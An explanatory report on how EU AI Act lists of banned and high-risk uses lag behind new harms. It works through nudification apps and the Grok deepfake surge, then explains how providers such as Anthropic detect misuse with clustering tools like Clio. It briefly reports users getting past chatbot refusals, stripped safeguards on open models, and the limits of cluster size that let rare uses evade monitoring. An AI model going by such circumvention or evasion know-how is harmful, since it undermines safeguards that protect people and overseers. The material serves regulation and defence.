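# Detecting newly dangerous AI uses before regulatory lists include them

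## How lists of risky AI uses work and where delay arises

Some laws on artificial intelligence (AI) attach duties and bans to a written list of uses. Only companies that sell AI for a listed use must meet the duties or stay off the market. Early detection means finding harmful uses that are not yet on any list, while they are still small in scale and controls can make a difference. It draws on AI companies' records, reports of harm and expert judgement, and its findings inform the slower work of changing the law.

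A use case is a purpose for which someone deploys an AI system, in a given setting and on given people. One model, the trained software that powers the system, can have several use cases. A language model can write a shop's advertising copy and also rank its job applicants, and European Union law treats only the second use as high-risk. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, note that an entry on the EU's list describes a purpose, an AI capability, a deployer and the people subject to the system. A change in any of these can take a product outside the entry. For example, the list includes scoring a person's creditworthiness but not a company's.

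Legislators have practical reasons to list uses. Most uses of a given model are harmless, so a rule aimed at the model would burden harmless uses, such as writing advertising copy, along with risky ones, such as hiring. A list also lets a company work out before launch whether it has duties. However, a law built this way, called a list-based regime, covers only the uses its drafters foresaw. A principle-based regime applies a general test to any case, foreseen or not. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is largely principle-based. It blacklists specific tricks, but it also bans any business practice that falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort consumers' decisions. This general ban can apply to AI without an amendment that names it. The European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) points out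 that the directive may already cover manipulative app designs, whether or not they use AI.

### The two lists in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, contains two lists of uses. Article 5 lists prohibited practices, and Annex III lists high-risk uses, for which companies may sell AI systems if they meet certain requirements. The Act also treats as high-risk some AI in products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices and toys, and it requires disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes. For any other AI system, the Act mainly encourages companies to follow voluntary codes. Companies must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whatever the system's level of risk.

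Article 5 originally contained eight bans. Two concern systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or by exploiting their age, disability or social situation. Three others cover social scoring, predicting crime from a person's profile alone, and inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety purposes. A legal commentary, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the three biometric bans, which cover scraping facial images to build recognition databases, inferring sensitive characteristics from biometric data, and real-time remote identification by police in public places. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two bans, one on AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent and one on those that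 generate child sexual abuse material.

Annex III groups the specific uses that count as high-risk under eight area headings. The examples below come from the *Annex III* page of artificialintelligenceact.eu's online edition of the Act.

| Area heading | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| 1. Biometrics | Remote identification; emotion recognition |
| 2. Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic or in water, gas, heating and electricity supply |
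| 3. Education and vocational training | Deciding admissions; detecting cheating in tests |
| 4. Employment and workers' management | Filtering job applications; monitoring staff performance |
| 5. Essential private and public services | Deciding eligibility for public benefits; credit scoring; pricing life and health insurance |
| 6. Law enforcement | Judging the reliability of evidence; estimating the risk that someone will reoffend |
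| 7. Migration, asylum and border control | Helping officials to examine asylum and visa applications |
| 8. Justice and democratic processes | Helping judges to apply the law; influencing how people vote |

The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *High-risk AI systems* that a system counts as high-risk when its use both falls in a listed area and serves one of the purposes specified there. The entries are precisely defined. For example, pricing life and health insurance is high-risk, but pricing motor insurance is not listed. Credit scoring is listed, but detecting financial fraud is expressly excepted.

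Most entries also depend on a system's "intended" purpose, meaning the one its provider states in instructions, sales material and technical documents. (A provider is the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name; a deployer is an organisation that uses one.) If a business repurposes a general-purpose system for a listed use, Article 25 makes that business the provider, with a provider's duties. Private individuals are treated differently because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. A use that people invent for a general chatbot can therefore spread widely without any company declaring it as a purpose, and a regulator who reads only product documentation will not find it.

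An Article 5 entry makes it unlawful to sell or use the system in the ways described. An Annex III entry triggers the obligations in Articles 8 to 49, 72 and 73. The provider must manage risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Before sale, the system must also undergo a conformity assessment, which checks it against these requirements. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (Ferrario, 2026) describes the result as a lifecycle regime, with assessment before sale, monitoring afterwards, and a new assessment whenever the provider substantially modifies the system.

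Under Article 6(3), the provider of a system within a listed use can exempt it from the high-risk class by declaring that it poses no significant risk and documenting the reasoning. Gasiola and colleagues warn that if providers choose how to measure risk, some will engage in "risk hacking", adjusting the measurement until the system falls into a lower class. For anyone running a detection system, this means a listed use can still be largely uncontrolled in practice.

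### How an entry gets onto a list

The smallest change is for the Commission to issue guidelines on what existing entries cover, which leaves the text of the list as it is. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* describes a draft with a part on the list's eight areas. Guidelines can settle whether a new product fits an existing entry, but they cannot add an entry.

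The Commission can add a use to Annex III without a new law by adopting a delegated act, a rule made under a power that an existing law gives it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* sets two conditions. The system must be intended for use in one of the eight existing areas, and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must be equal to or greater than that of systems already on the list. The Commission assesses this risk using eleven criteria, including how widely the system is used, whether the people affected can opt out, how easily the outcome can be reversed, the system's benefits, and whether other EU law already prevents the harm.

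Two of the criteria are important for early detection. One is the extent to which a system "has been used or is likely to be used". Another covers both past harm and "significant concerns" about likely harm, as shown, for instance, by reports or documented allegations to national authorities. Under this wording, the European Commission may list a use before it has hurt many people. The Commission's own reading sounds stricter, since it says that novelty or public concern will not suffice and that the risk must be "demonstrable and comparable". It is unclear how to make the comparison. Gasiola and colleagues found no official method for calculating risk in the Act's impact assessment or in later Commission guidelines, and Article 7 does not specify whether a new use must match the most dangerous listed use, the least dangerous one or something in between.

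Once adopted, a delegated act goes to the European Parliament and the Council, the body of member state governments. It enters into force only if neither objects within three months. Either can extend that period by three more months, and it ends early if both say they will not object. The Commission holds the power to adopt these acts for five years from 1 August 2024, and that power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes it.

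Adding a new area heading or a new prohibition requires legislation, which the Commission proposes and Parliament and Council must agree on. None of the eight headings covers friendship, romance or mental wellbeing, so adding a harmful kind of companion chatbot to the lists would in most cases require legislation, which can take years. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it was published in July 2024, and it will take full effect in 2028. The 2026 amendment took eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to publication, and its new bans could be added to a bill already under negotiation. If a harmful use surfaces when no suitable bill is open, banning it would require a new bill.

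Article 112 requires the Commission to assess once a year whether Annex III or Article 5 needs amending. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must also report on whether to extend the area headings or add new ones. A wider evaluation of the Act is due by 2 August 2029 and then every four years, and an assessment of enforcement is due by 2 August 2031. Article 112 does not oblige anyone to change a list, and its deadlines do not stop the Commission from proposing an amendment between reviews.

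Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*, reported that the Commission had missed the August 2025 deadline for its first yearly review. The review appeared on 20 May 2026 and identified a possible gap in the bans on sexual deepfakes.

A list entry has no legal force until its date of application, and the European Parliament and Council moved several of those dates in 2026.

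| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original Article 5 bans |
| 2 August 2026 | Rules for enforcing those bans |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new Article 5 bans |
| 2 December 2027 | Core duties for Annex III uses (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Core duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

As of early December 2026, the core duties for Annex III uses do not yet apply to anyone. It is unclear whether the Commission can add to the annex yet, because its delegated power runs from 2024 but artificialintelligenceact.eu lists Article 7 itself as applying from December 2027. This makes little practical difference, since a use added today would carry no core duties before then anyway. Systems already on the market come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly after the application date, but those intended for public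 authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

### The stages of delay

The time between the birth of a harmful use and a working legal control has two parts. Detection delay runs from the use's first appearance to its recognition by someone able to act on it. Listing delay runs from that recognition to a legal control that an authority can enforce. The second part divides again:

total delay = detection delay + assessment + decision + entry into application

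Assessment is the time a responsible body needs to conclude that the use should be controlled. Decision is the time from that conclusion to the adoption of a legal text. Entry into application is the time from adoption until the text is binding and someone can enforce it. The delay therefore includes the eighteen months when Article 5's original bans applied but the rules for enforcing them did not.

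Suppose the Commission recognises a new use in the employment area just after finishing a yearly review, and leaves it for the next one. Assessment takes twelve months, drafting and expert consultation take perhaps six, and the objection period adds three to six. If companies then get a year to prepare, the total listing delay is 33 to 36 months. The length of the objection period comes from the Act, and the other figures are assumptions. The Commission could shorten the assessment period, since Article 7 does not tie delegated acts to the yearly review.

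"Someone able to act" can also mean an AI provider that can close accounts, and the provider may recognise a harmful use long before any regulator hears of it. The listing delay then includes the months between the provider recognising the use and the regulator learning of it, even if no official was slow. Anyone measuring delay should record both dates.

### What delay costs while a use is growing

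A use that doubles every three months grows by a factor of 2^(t/3) after t months. It is 4 times its original size after 6 months of delay, 16 times after 12 months and 256 times after 24. Saving three months at any stage, whether detection or drafting, halves the level of use when the control takes effect. It also roughly halves the total use up to that point, because the last three months contain about as much use as all the earlier months combined.

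No real use keeps doubling indefinitely. A use that began with 1,000 users and doubled every three months would pass one billion users in five years, more than twice the population of the EU. Growth slows as fewer potential users remain, and it slows sooner if rivals draw users away, app stores remove the product or bad publicity puts people off. The standard model of growth with a ceiling is the logistic curve, in which the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of potential users already reached. The table compares constant doubling with logistic growth for a hypothetical use that starts with 1,000 users. The last column assumes 100,000 potential users in total.

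| Delay | Steady doubling | Growth with a ceiling of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4,000 | about 3,900 |
| 12 months | 16,000 | about 13,900 |
| 24 months | 256,000 | about 72,100 |

At six months the two columns are almost the same, so early growth figures give little indication of where adoption will level off. By 24 months they differ more than threefold, but even at the lower figure, nearly three-quarters of the people who would ever take up the use have already done so. Levelling off limits the harm that a late control fails to prevent, but it does not shorten the delay.

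### False alarms, misses and lead time

A signal is evidence that a new use exists, is growing or is causing harm. A detection system turns signals into flags, which are recommendations that someone assess a use. A false alarm is a flag on a use that turns out not to need control. A miss is a use that needed control but that the system failed to flag in time. Lowering the threshold for a flag reduces misses but adds false alarms.

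False alarms can outnumber correct flags because seriously harmful uses are rare. A team might screen 1,000 new uses in a year, 10 of which deserve control, flagging 8 of those and missing 2. If it also wrongly flagged 50 of the other 990, only 8 of its 58 flags, about one in seven, would be right, even though it judged 95 per cent of the harmless uses correctly. That may still be worthwhile when a flag takes a few days of an analyst's time and a miss allows a year of doubling, but it would not be if every flag led straight to a ban. Misses are harder to count than false alarms because they are discovered only when the harm is.

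Lead time is the time between a signal and a later event that the person measuring must specify, usually the point at which harm becomes widespread. It is useful only when compared with the listing delay. If a signal arrives six months before harm becomes widespread, but the system takes eighteen months to produce an enforceable control, the harm will be widespread for a year before the law applies.

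## A worked case: AI nudification apps from 2019 to the EU ban of December 2026

Nudification apps use AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person, usually a woman or girl who has not consented, into a realistic fake nude. The first widely known app appeared in June 2019, and the EU's ban began to apply almost seven and a half years later. Journalists, researchers and regulators documented much of that period, so each stage of the delay can be measured.

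| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 June 2019 | The DeepNude app goes on sale |
| October 2020 | Researchers count more than 100,000 victims of a Telegram bot; Italy's data protection authority opens an inquiry |
| March 2022 | The European Commission proposes making it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes |
| August 2024 | San Francisco's City Attorney sues the operators of 16 sites |
| May 2025 | The US Take It Down Act becomes law |
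| October 2025 | Italy's data protection authority acts against the Clothoff site |
| Late December 2025 | The chatbot Grok gains image editing |
| January 2026 | UK and EU regulators open investigations into X |
| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and Council provisionally agree on an EU ban |
| 8 July 2026 | They sign Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban begins to apply |

### From one app to a market

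DeepNude was a program for Windows and Linux that worked only on pictures of women. The technology site Motherboard reported on it three days after its release, and the developer withdrew it the next day. Copies kept circulating, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram was running a version of the software on photos that users sent it. The research company Sensity found that users had publicly shared fake nudes of at least 104,852 women by the end of July 2020. The number of victims was probably higher, since Sensity could not count images that users kept private.

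Commercial websites came next, and in 2023 Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, counted 34 providers, with more than 24 million unique visitors in September of that year. Children also used the tools. AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy group, has reported on cases in Spanish schools and cites the magazine Spiegel's finding that fake nudes of young women and girls were made at more than 500 South Korean schools and universities in 2024. Some perpetrators used the images for blackmail.

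These sites depended on large technology companies for customers and services. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted more than 25,000 advertisements for nudification tools on Meta's platforms during 2025. Five of the ten leading sites used Cloudflare's internet services, and six let users log in with a Google account. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that examined ten such sites, found that a Google search immediately brought up pages comparing and promoting them, so a regulator could have found the market the same way.

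The market's growth rate is harder to establish. San Francisco's City Attorney counted 200 million visits to 16 sites in the first half of 2024, or about 33 million a month. Indicator counted just over 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported more than 38 million visits to the ten most visited sites in October 2026. These figures cover different sets of sites, so they cannot be used to calculate growth. Anyone monitoring a use like this would need to track a fixed set of sites and record new ones separately.

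### Grok and the EU's decision

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, available on the social network X. Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, trace the surge in sexual deepfakes on X to the launch of Grok's picture-editing feature in late December 2025. Users could alter a photo of a real person with a short text request and post the result on X. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, gives a figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of Grok's output.

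Until then, EU law had dealt with deepfakes mainly through privacy and transparency rules, according to Euronews (2026). The Commission's original proposal for the Digital Omnibus did not ban nudification apps. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Koever, 2026) attributes the ban to an initiative by members of the European Parliament. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who led Parliament's work on the bill, told Euronews that people had seen a gap in the law and considered the Omnibus a chance to close it. National governments also discussed the change, which *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) calls the "Grok amendment".

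HumanXAI (2026) dates the provisional agreement between the European Parliament and the Council to 7 May 2026, just over four months after Grok's new feature appeared. Parliament approved the text on 16 June. The Commission's yearly review, which identified the gap by analysing incidents, came out thirteen days after the deal, so its publication cannot have prompted the ban.

### What the new prohibitions cover

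Point (ba), the first new entry in Article 5(1), covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or that person in sexually explicit activity. It applies to images, video and audio made without the person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Point (bb) covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, as a 2011 EU directive defines it. Point (bb) makes an exception where national law gives a right to produce such material, for instance in police investigations or when testing whether a system complies with the ban.

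Both bans apply to companies that supply AI systems intended to produce the prohibited material. They also apply to suppliers of systems with other purposes if a system's design or capabilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. This second test extends the bans to general chatbots and image generators. A business or other deployer breaks the law only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material.

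The regulation's introductory text lists safeguards that a provider could adopt, such as removing sexual material from training data, training the model to refuse requests, filtering prompts and outputs, and giving people a way to report abuse. The safeguards must reflect the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the prohibited material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The European Parliament and Council also require providers to correct misuse that they observe or others report, so a provider cannot rely on a filter that worked at launch if users later find a way around it. Koever notes that OpenAI and Google already block requests for sexual images of people, though users can get past the blocks.

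The ban does not cover realistic, partly nude images that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity. AlgorithmWatch points out that some tools sexualise people by showing them in underwear or swimsuits, and Grok users did this too. The ban that Grok prompted will usually not cover an image of an adult in a swimsuit, so sellers can still offer a similar product.

Under the AI Act, violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or, for companies, up to 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized firms. A nudification site with annual turnover of €5 million would therefore face a maximum fine of €350,000.

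### What other laws did before the ban

Regulators could use several broader laws before the EU named nudification in the AI Act. San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued nudification sites under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices in general. By June 2025, about ten months after the suit, one company had agreed to pay $100,000 and ten of the sites were offline or no longer accessible in California. The law applied to the sites without an amendment, but Chiu did not sue until five years after DeepNude appeared.

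MLex's *Clothoff fake nudity AI tool banned from using Italian users' personal data* (2025) reported on 3 October that Italy's data protection authority had imposed an immediate temporary ban on Clothoff's use of Italian users' personal data. The authority gets its powers from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which had applied since May 2018, a year before DeepNude. It had also opened an inquiry into Telegram over the nudification bot in October 2020. In this case a general law was available from the start, and the delay was in using it against the commercial sites.

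The UK's Online Safety Act requires online services to protect users from illegal content and children from pornography. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, began investigating Itai Tech, the operator of a nudification site, in May 2025. That November it fined the company £50,000 for failing to check users' ages, so the penalty did not establish that offering the tool to adults was unlawful.

Regulators moved faster on Grok. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation seven days later. The European Commission opened one on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which obliges very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Ireland's data protection authority followed in February. Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok by 11 January, and in mid-January X announced that it would stop Grok from editing photos of real people to show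 them in revealing clothing. That change is difficult to credit to any one law because several governments and the public were applying pressure at once.

| Action | Law used | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco against 16 sites | Unfair competition | About 10 months from suit to first settlement |
| Italy against Clothoff | Data protection | Immediate effect once ordered |
| Ofcom against Itai Tech | Online Safety Act | About 6 months from investigation to fine |
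| Ofcom against X | Online Safety Act | 7 days from first contact to investigation |
| Commission against X | Digital Services Act | About a month from Grok's new feature to investigation |

Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its Grok investigation in October, nine months after opening it. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee that month, Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, explained why orders to disrupt or block a site take so long. Ofcom must show a court that a breach is continuing, so a site can avoid an order by blocking British visitors and later return. Even an interim order requires nearly as much evidence as a full one. Griffiths suggested a new power to require urgent action from companies without first going to court.

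Vergnolle argues that the Digital Services Act should have helped prevent the Grok scandal, and asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or better enforcement of those it has. There is some evidence for both. General laws allowed regulators to act against nudification before anyone had listed it, but mostly by targeting related problems such as the handling of personal data, missing age checks or a platform's risk management. The new ban applies to supplying the tool itself, and authorities can act without waiting for a particular victim to come forward.

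The United States passed a specific law, the Take It Down Act, but it targets images rather than apps. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. Senators introduced the bill in June 2024, the president signed it on 19 May 2025, and the removal duty applied a year later, about 23 months after the bill was introduced. This suggests that even a narrowly drafted law can take a long time to apply in full.

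### Which stage caused the delay

The EU ban began 2,719 days after DeepNude's release. To divide that period into stages, we need a date when someone able to act recognised this use of AI. Three dates are reasonable. The earliest is 26 June 2019, when Motherboard published a report that led the developer to withdraw the app. The next is 23 October 2020, when Italy's data protection authority announced its inquiry into Telegram. The latest is 8 March 2022, when the Commission proposed a directive on violence against women that would criminalise making and publishing sexual deepfakes.

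In the table, the assessment stage ends with the provisional deal of 7 May 2026, the decision stage ends on 8 July, when Parliament and the Council signed the regulation, and the entry-into-application stage ends on 2 December.

| Recognition date | Detection | Assessment | Decision | Entry into application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June 2019 | 3 days (0.1%) | 2,507 days (92%) | 62 days (2%) | 147 days (5%) |
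| 23 October 2020 | 488 days (18%) | 2,022 days (74%) | 62 days (2%) | 147 days (5%) |
| 8 March 2022 | 989 days (36%) | 1,521 days (56%) | 62 days (2%) | 147 days (5%) |

The boundary between assessment and decision is debatable, because many lawmakers had made up their minds before the May deal. Moving it would not change the two stages' combined share of the delay, which is 94, 77 or 58 per cent depending on the recognition date. Late decision was therefore the main cause in all three versions. "Assessment" is a loose term for most of this period, since no EU body was formally considering whether to ban these apps.

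The Commission had known about sexual deepfakes for years before Grok drew attention to the problem in January 2026, and Parliament and Council had adopted its directive in May 2024. If recognition is instead dated from 1 January 2026, detection takes up 88 per cent of the delay, but that date marks when the problem received more attention, not when EU lawmakers first recognised it. Finding the apps sooner would not have been enough, though a detection system could have influenced how much attention they received by giving lawmakers regular figures on victims and traffic.

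Lawmakers could also have banned nudification apps in the AI Act itself, which was open until 2024, but they chose disclosure rules for deepfakes. Had they included nudification among the original prohibitions, the ban would have applied from 2 February 2025, 22 months before the ban they later passed through the Omnibus. That later ban became binding about eleven months after Grok's new feature appeared.

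### The first days of enforcement

On the morning the ban began, Mantzarlis found that nine of the ten most visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. That afternoon, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) also reported nine of ten, citing research by the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament. The traffic figures are so similar that the two reports probably share data and should not count as independent confirmation. The only site that appeared to be down was governed by Estonian law.

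A reachable site is not necessarily violating the ban, which allows images made with consent. Most of the sites ask users to tick a box or dismiss a warning confirming that they have permission. Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a photorealistic, AI-generated picture of a nonexistent person. None rejected it because of its content, eight began to undress it without payment, and six produced a free nude image. Because the person was not real, the test could not show whether the sites would block a non-consensual image. Still, a tick box provides little evidence of consent, and the regulation expects tools made for intimate images to collect and demonstrate consent reliably. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either gain full access to how the sites process photos or test the sites with real pictures donated for the purpose.

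Some countries had nobody to carry out such tests. In a press release a week before the ban, the Green party named Austria, Belgium and Croatia as the three member states that still lacked an enforcement authority (Grüne, 2026). The deadline for appointing one had been 2 August 2025, sixteen months before the ban began. Belgium intends to give its telecoms regulator the central role, but The Brussels Times reported that parliament had not yet approved the necessary law or set a date for a vote. Germany was better prepared. Its Bundesnetzagentur took on the job in summer 2026, with more than 40 new posts, according to Koever.

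National authorities are responsible for most nudification sites, while the Commission supervises AI built into very large platforms, such as Grok on X. The Commission's AI Office also supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If a national authority asks the office to act on a system that only the office supervises, the office has up to four months to say whether it will. A use that doubles every three months would grow to about two and a half times its size in four months.

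The Commission first acted through the Digital Services Act. On 2 December, it asked Google Play, Google Search, Apple's App Store and Meta how they were preventing the spread of these apps, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. This could mean fewer people find the sites, even when the operators are outside the EU. The Commission also published draft guidelines on the ban that day and invited comments until 8 January 2027, so companies had to comply before the guidance was final.

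Closing the best-known sites would leave the underlying technology available. At least two of the sites that Mantzarlis examined sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba releases for anyone to download. The Next Web reports that the research group AI Forensics audited image tools on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and found that only 3 per cent of the image tools it checked moderated their own output. Koever explains that under the new rules, someone who removes the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the modified system. Authorities must first identify that person, which is harder than finding a website with a brand name and millions of visitors.

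## Finding new uses in AI providers' usage data

Outsiders had to piece together the spread of nudification apps from web traffic, advertisements and Telegram posts. A company that runs a general chatbot has a more direct source in its usage telemetry, the records of what people ask its systems to do. These records are hard to study because users send millions of messages a day, many of them private, and a search for known kinds of misuse will not find a new one.

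In December 2024, the AI company Anthropic published *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system for studying usage data without deciding beforehand what to look for. Anthropic's model, Claude, summarises a large sample of conversations, and software sorts the summaries into groups. When Anthropic uses the system for research, analysts read descriptions of the groups and do not see the conversations. Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to an update to its shorter account for general readers, also cited as *Clio* (Anthropic, 2024).

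### How Clio sorts conversations

Clio starts with a sample of conversations, usually a random one. A small, cheap version of Claude answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done and in which language. Each answer is called a facet. The answer about the task is at most two sentences long, and Claude is instructed to leave out names, places and other identifying details.

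Another model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. Sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers, so "rank these job applicants" is close to "score these CVs" even though they share only one word. An algorithm called k-means then divides the embeddings into k groups, or clusters. It places k provisional centres, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its conversations, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Anthropic chooses k, which can be in the many thousands, and keeps the value secret because it would reveal how much coordinated activity could go undetected.

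For each cluster, a larger version of Claude then reads 50 random summaries from inside it and the 50 closest summaries from outside it, and writes a title and short description that distinguish the two sets. Claude also groups the clusters under broader headings, so an analyst can open a heading such as "Writing" and find a cluster of formulaic text for search engines. Analysts can colour a map of the clusters by size, growth rate or safety score.

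Clio has four privacy layers:

- Claude omits private details when it summarises a conversation.
- Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts.
- Claude omits private details again when it describes a cluster.
- Claude checks the finished descriptions and removes any that could identify a person or small group.

Tamkin and colleagues checked 5,000 conversations for private information at each stage of the process. They found it in about 10 per cent of the raw conversations, 1.5 per cent of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. Claude did the grading, and it was right on 98 per cent of 1,237 test examples with known answers.

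To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 synthetic chats in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio placed 94 per cent under the correct topic, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. For chats on harmful topics the figure was 84 per cent, which the researchers attribute partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material. These results are limited evidence that Clio can discover new uses, because the researchers gave it the list of correct topics to sort the clusters into. When they ran it without the list, they judged most of the groupings sensible but did not score them. To test whether it would notice a new use, a team could plant synthetic chats about an invented one and see whether its analysts find it.

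The method is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running it on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, including $45 to summarise them.

### Why safety runs work differently

Anthropic also uses Clio to enforce its rules. For this, it removes the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and it can link results to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says that only a small number of authorised staff can see these results. A public report can leave out small groups because it needs only the general pattern, but an enforcement team has to know which accounts to investigate, and a minimum size would let abusers hide by keeping their numbers low. Anthropic does not ban accounts automatically because of a cluster, and staff review the conversations first.

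Tamkin and colleagues describe three cases of abuse found by clustering conversations. In one, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam, which Anthropic removed. In another, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. In the third, accounts were reselling access to Claude. These cases show that clustering can expose coordination that is hard to see in individual messages. They are weaker evidence that it can find a harmful purpose nobody had thought of, because all three activities already violated Anthropic's policies.

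Anthropic came closer to such a search in October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer's desktop. Staff ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude used this ability, looking for harms that pre-launch testing had missed. They used the results to adjust safety measures and act against accounts. The paper does not report which new uses they found or how quickly, so the exercise cannot be used to estimate detection delay.

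Clio also helped Anthropic find errors in its filters. Claude rated conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and the researchers compared each cluster's average rating with how often the filters had flagged it. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they differed, the filters had often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they had wrongly flagged job seekers' CVs and combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons. A detection team can use such disagreements as a possible sign of new harms, since a filter built for known harms may respond weakly to a new one.

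### How common a use must be before it appears

Public reports leave out small clusters, which delays detection by anyone who relies on the reports. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Google researchers Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) excluded clusters of fewer than 50 conversations. With that minimum, a sample of 100,000 conversations can reveal a use only if it makes up at least 1 in 2,000 of them. A sample of one million lowers the requirement to 1 in 20,000.

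If m is the minimum cluster size, N the sample size and p the use's starting share of conversations, the number of doublings needed is:

doublings = log₂(m ÷ (N × p))

The table applies this to a use that starts at one in a million conversations and doubles its share every three months. The costs are scaled up from Clio's 2024 estimate.

| Sample | Share needed | Doublings | Time | Approximate cost |
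|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 9.0 | 27 months | $49 |
| 1 million | 1 in 20,000 | 5.6 | 17 months | $490 |
| 10 million | 1 in 200,000 | 2.3 | 7 months | $4,900 |

A tenfold larger sample brings detection forward by about ten months, at little cost to a large AI company. However, these detection times are optimistic. At exactly the share needed, the sample contains 50 relevant conversations on average, so it will contain fewer than 50 nearly half the time by chance. A provider's total traffic may also be growing, which would slow the rise in the new use's share. If total traffic doubles every year and the number of conversations about the new use doubles every three months, reaching 1 in 2,000 takes about 36 months instead of 27.

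Clustering can hide a use even after it passes the minimum. K-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, whether or not it fits well, and Clio's cost estimate is based on an average of 100 conversations per cluster. Fifty conversations about a new use may therefore be split between several clusters or absorbed by a larger one. Suppose 50 requests to undress people in photographs end up in a cluster of 1,000 requests to edit photographs. Claude reads 50 summaries to name the cluster, and only two or three of them would be about undressing. Because Claude is instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries, the analyst would probably see a cluster about photo editing.

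Cluster titles can also overstate harm. Claude is instructed to favour clear descriptions of harm, and Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that titles tend to emphasise the most concerning conversations in a cluster. Legal guidance, for example, may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Someone has to check a sample of the underlying conversations before treating an alarming title as a finding.

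One remedy is to filter conversations before clustering them. During the 2024 US election campaign, Anthropic had Claude select conversations about politics and voting, and ran Clio only on those. If a filter keeps 1 per cent of traffic, including every instance of the new use, a use found in one in a million conversations rises to one in 10,000. A sample of one million filtered conversations would then include about 100 relevant ones, enough to pass a minimum of 50. To get that sample, the provider would have to screen 100 million conversations, which would cost roughly $30,000 at Clio's prices. The provider must also guess which part of its traffic to examine, which is easiest just after it launches a new feature.

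The choice of facet also matters, because a question about the task may group an applicant improving a CV with an employer rejecting one, although EU law treats only the employer's use as high-risk. Asking who is using the result and whom it concerns would be closer to how Annex III defines its entries.

### What providers have published since 2024

Other large providers now publish aggregate usage data, but much of it comes from sorting conversations into categories chosen in advance. According to *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT used five classifiers with up to 333 fixed labels each and published only results that covered at least 100 users. Fixed labels make it easy to compare months, but they hide any use that has no label of its own, because it is counted under the nearest existing category or "other".

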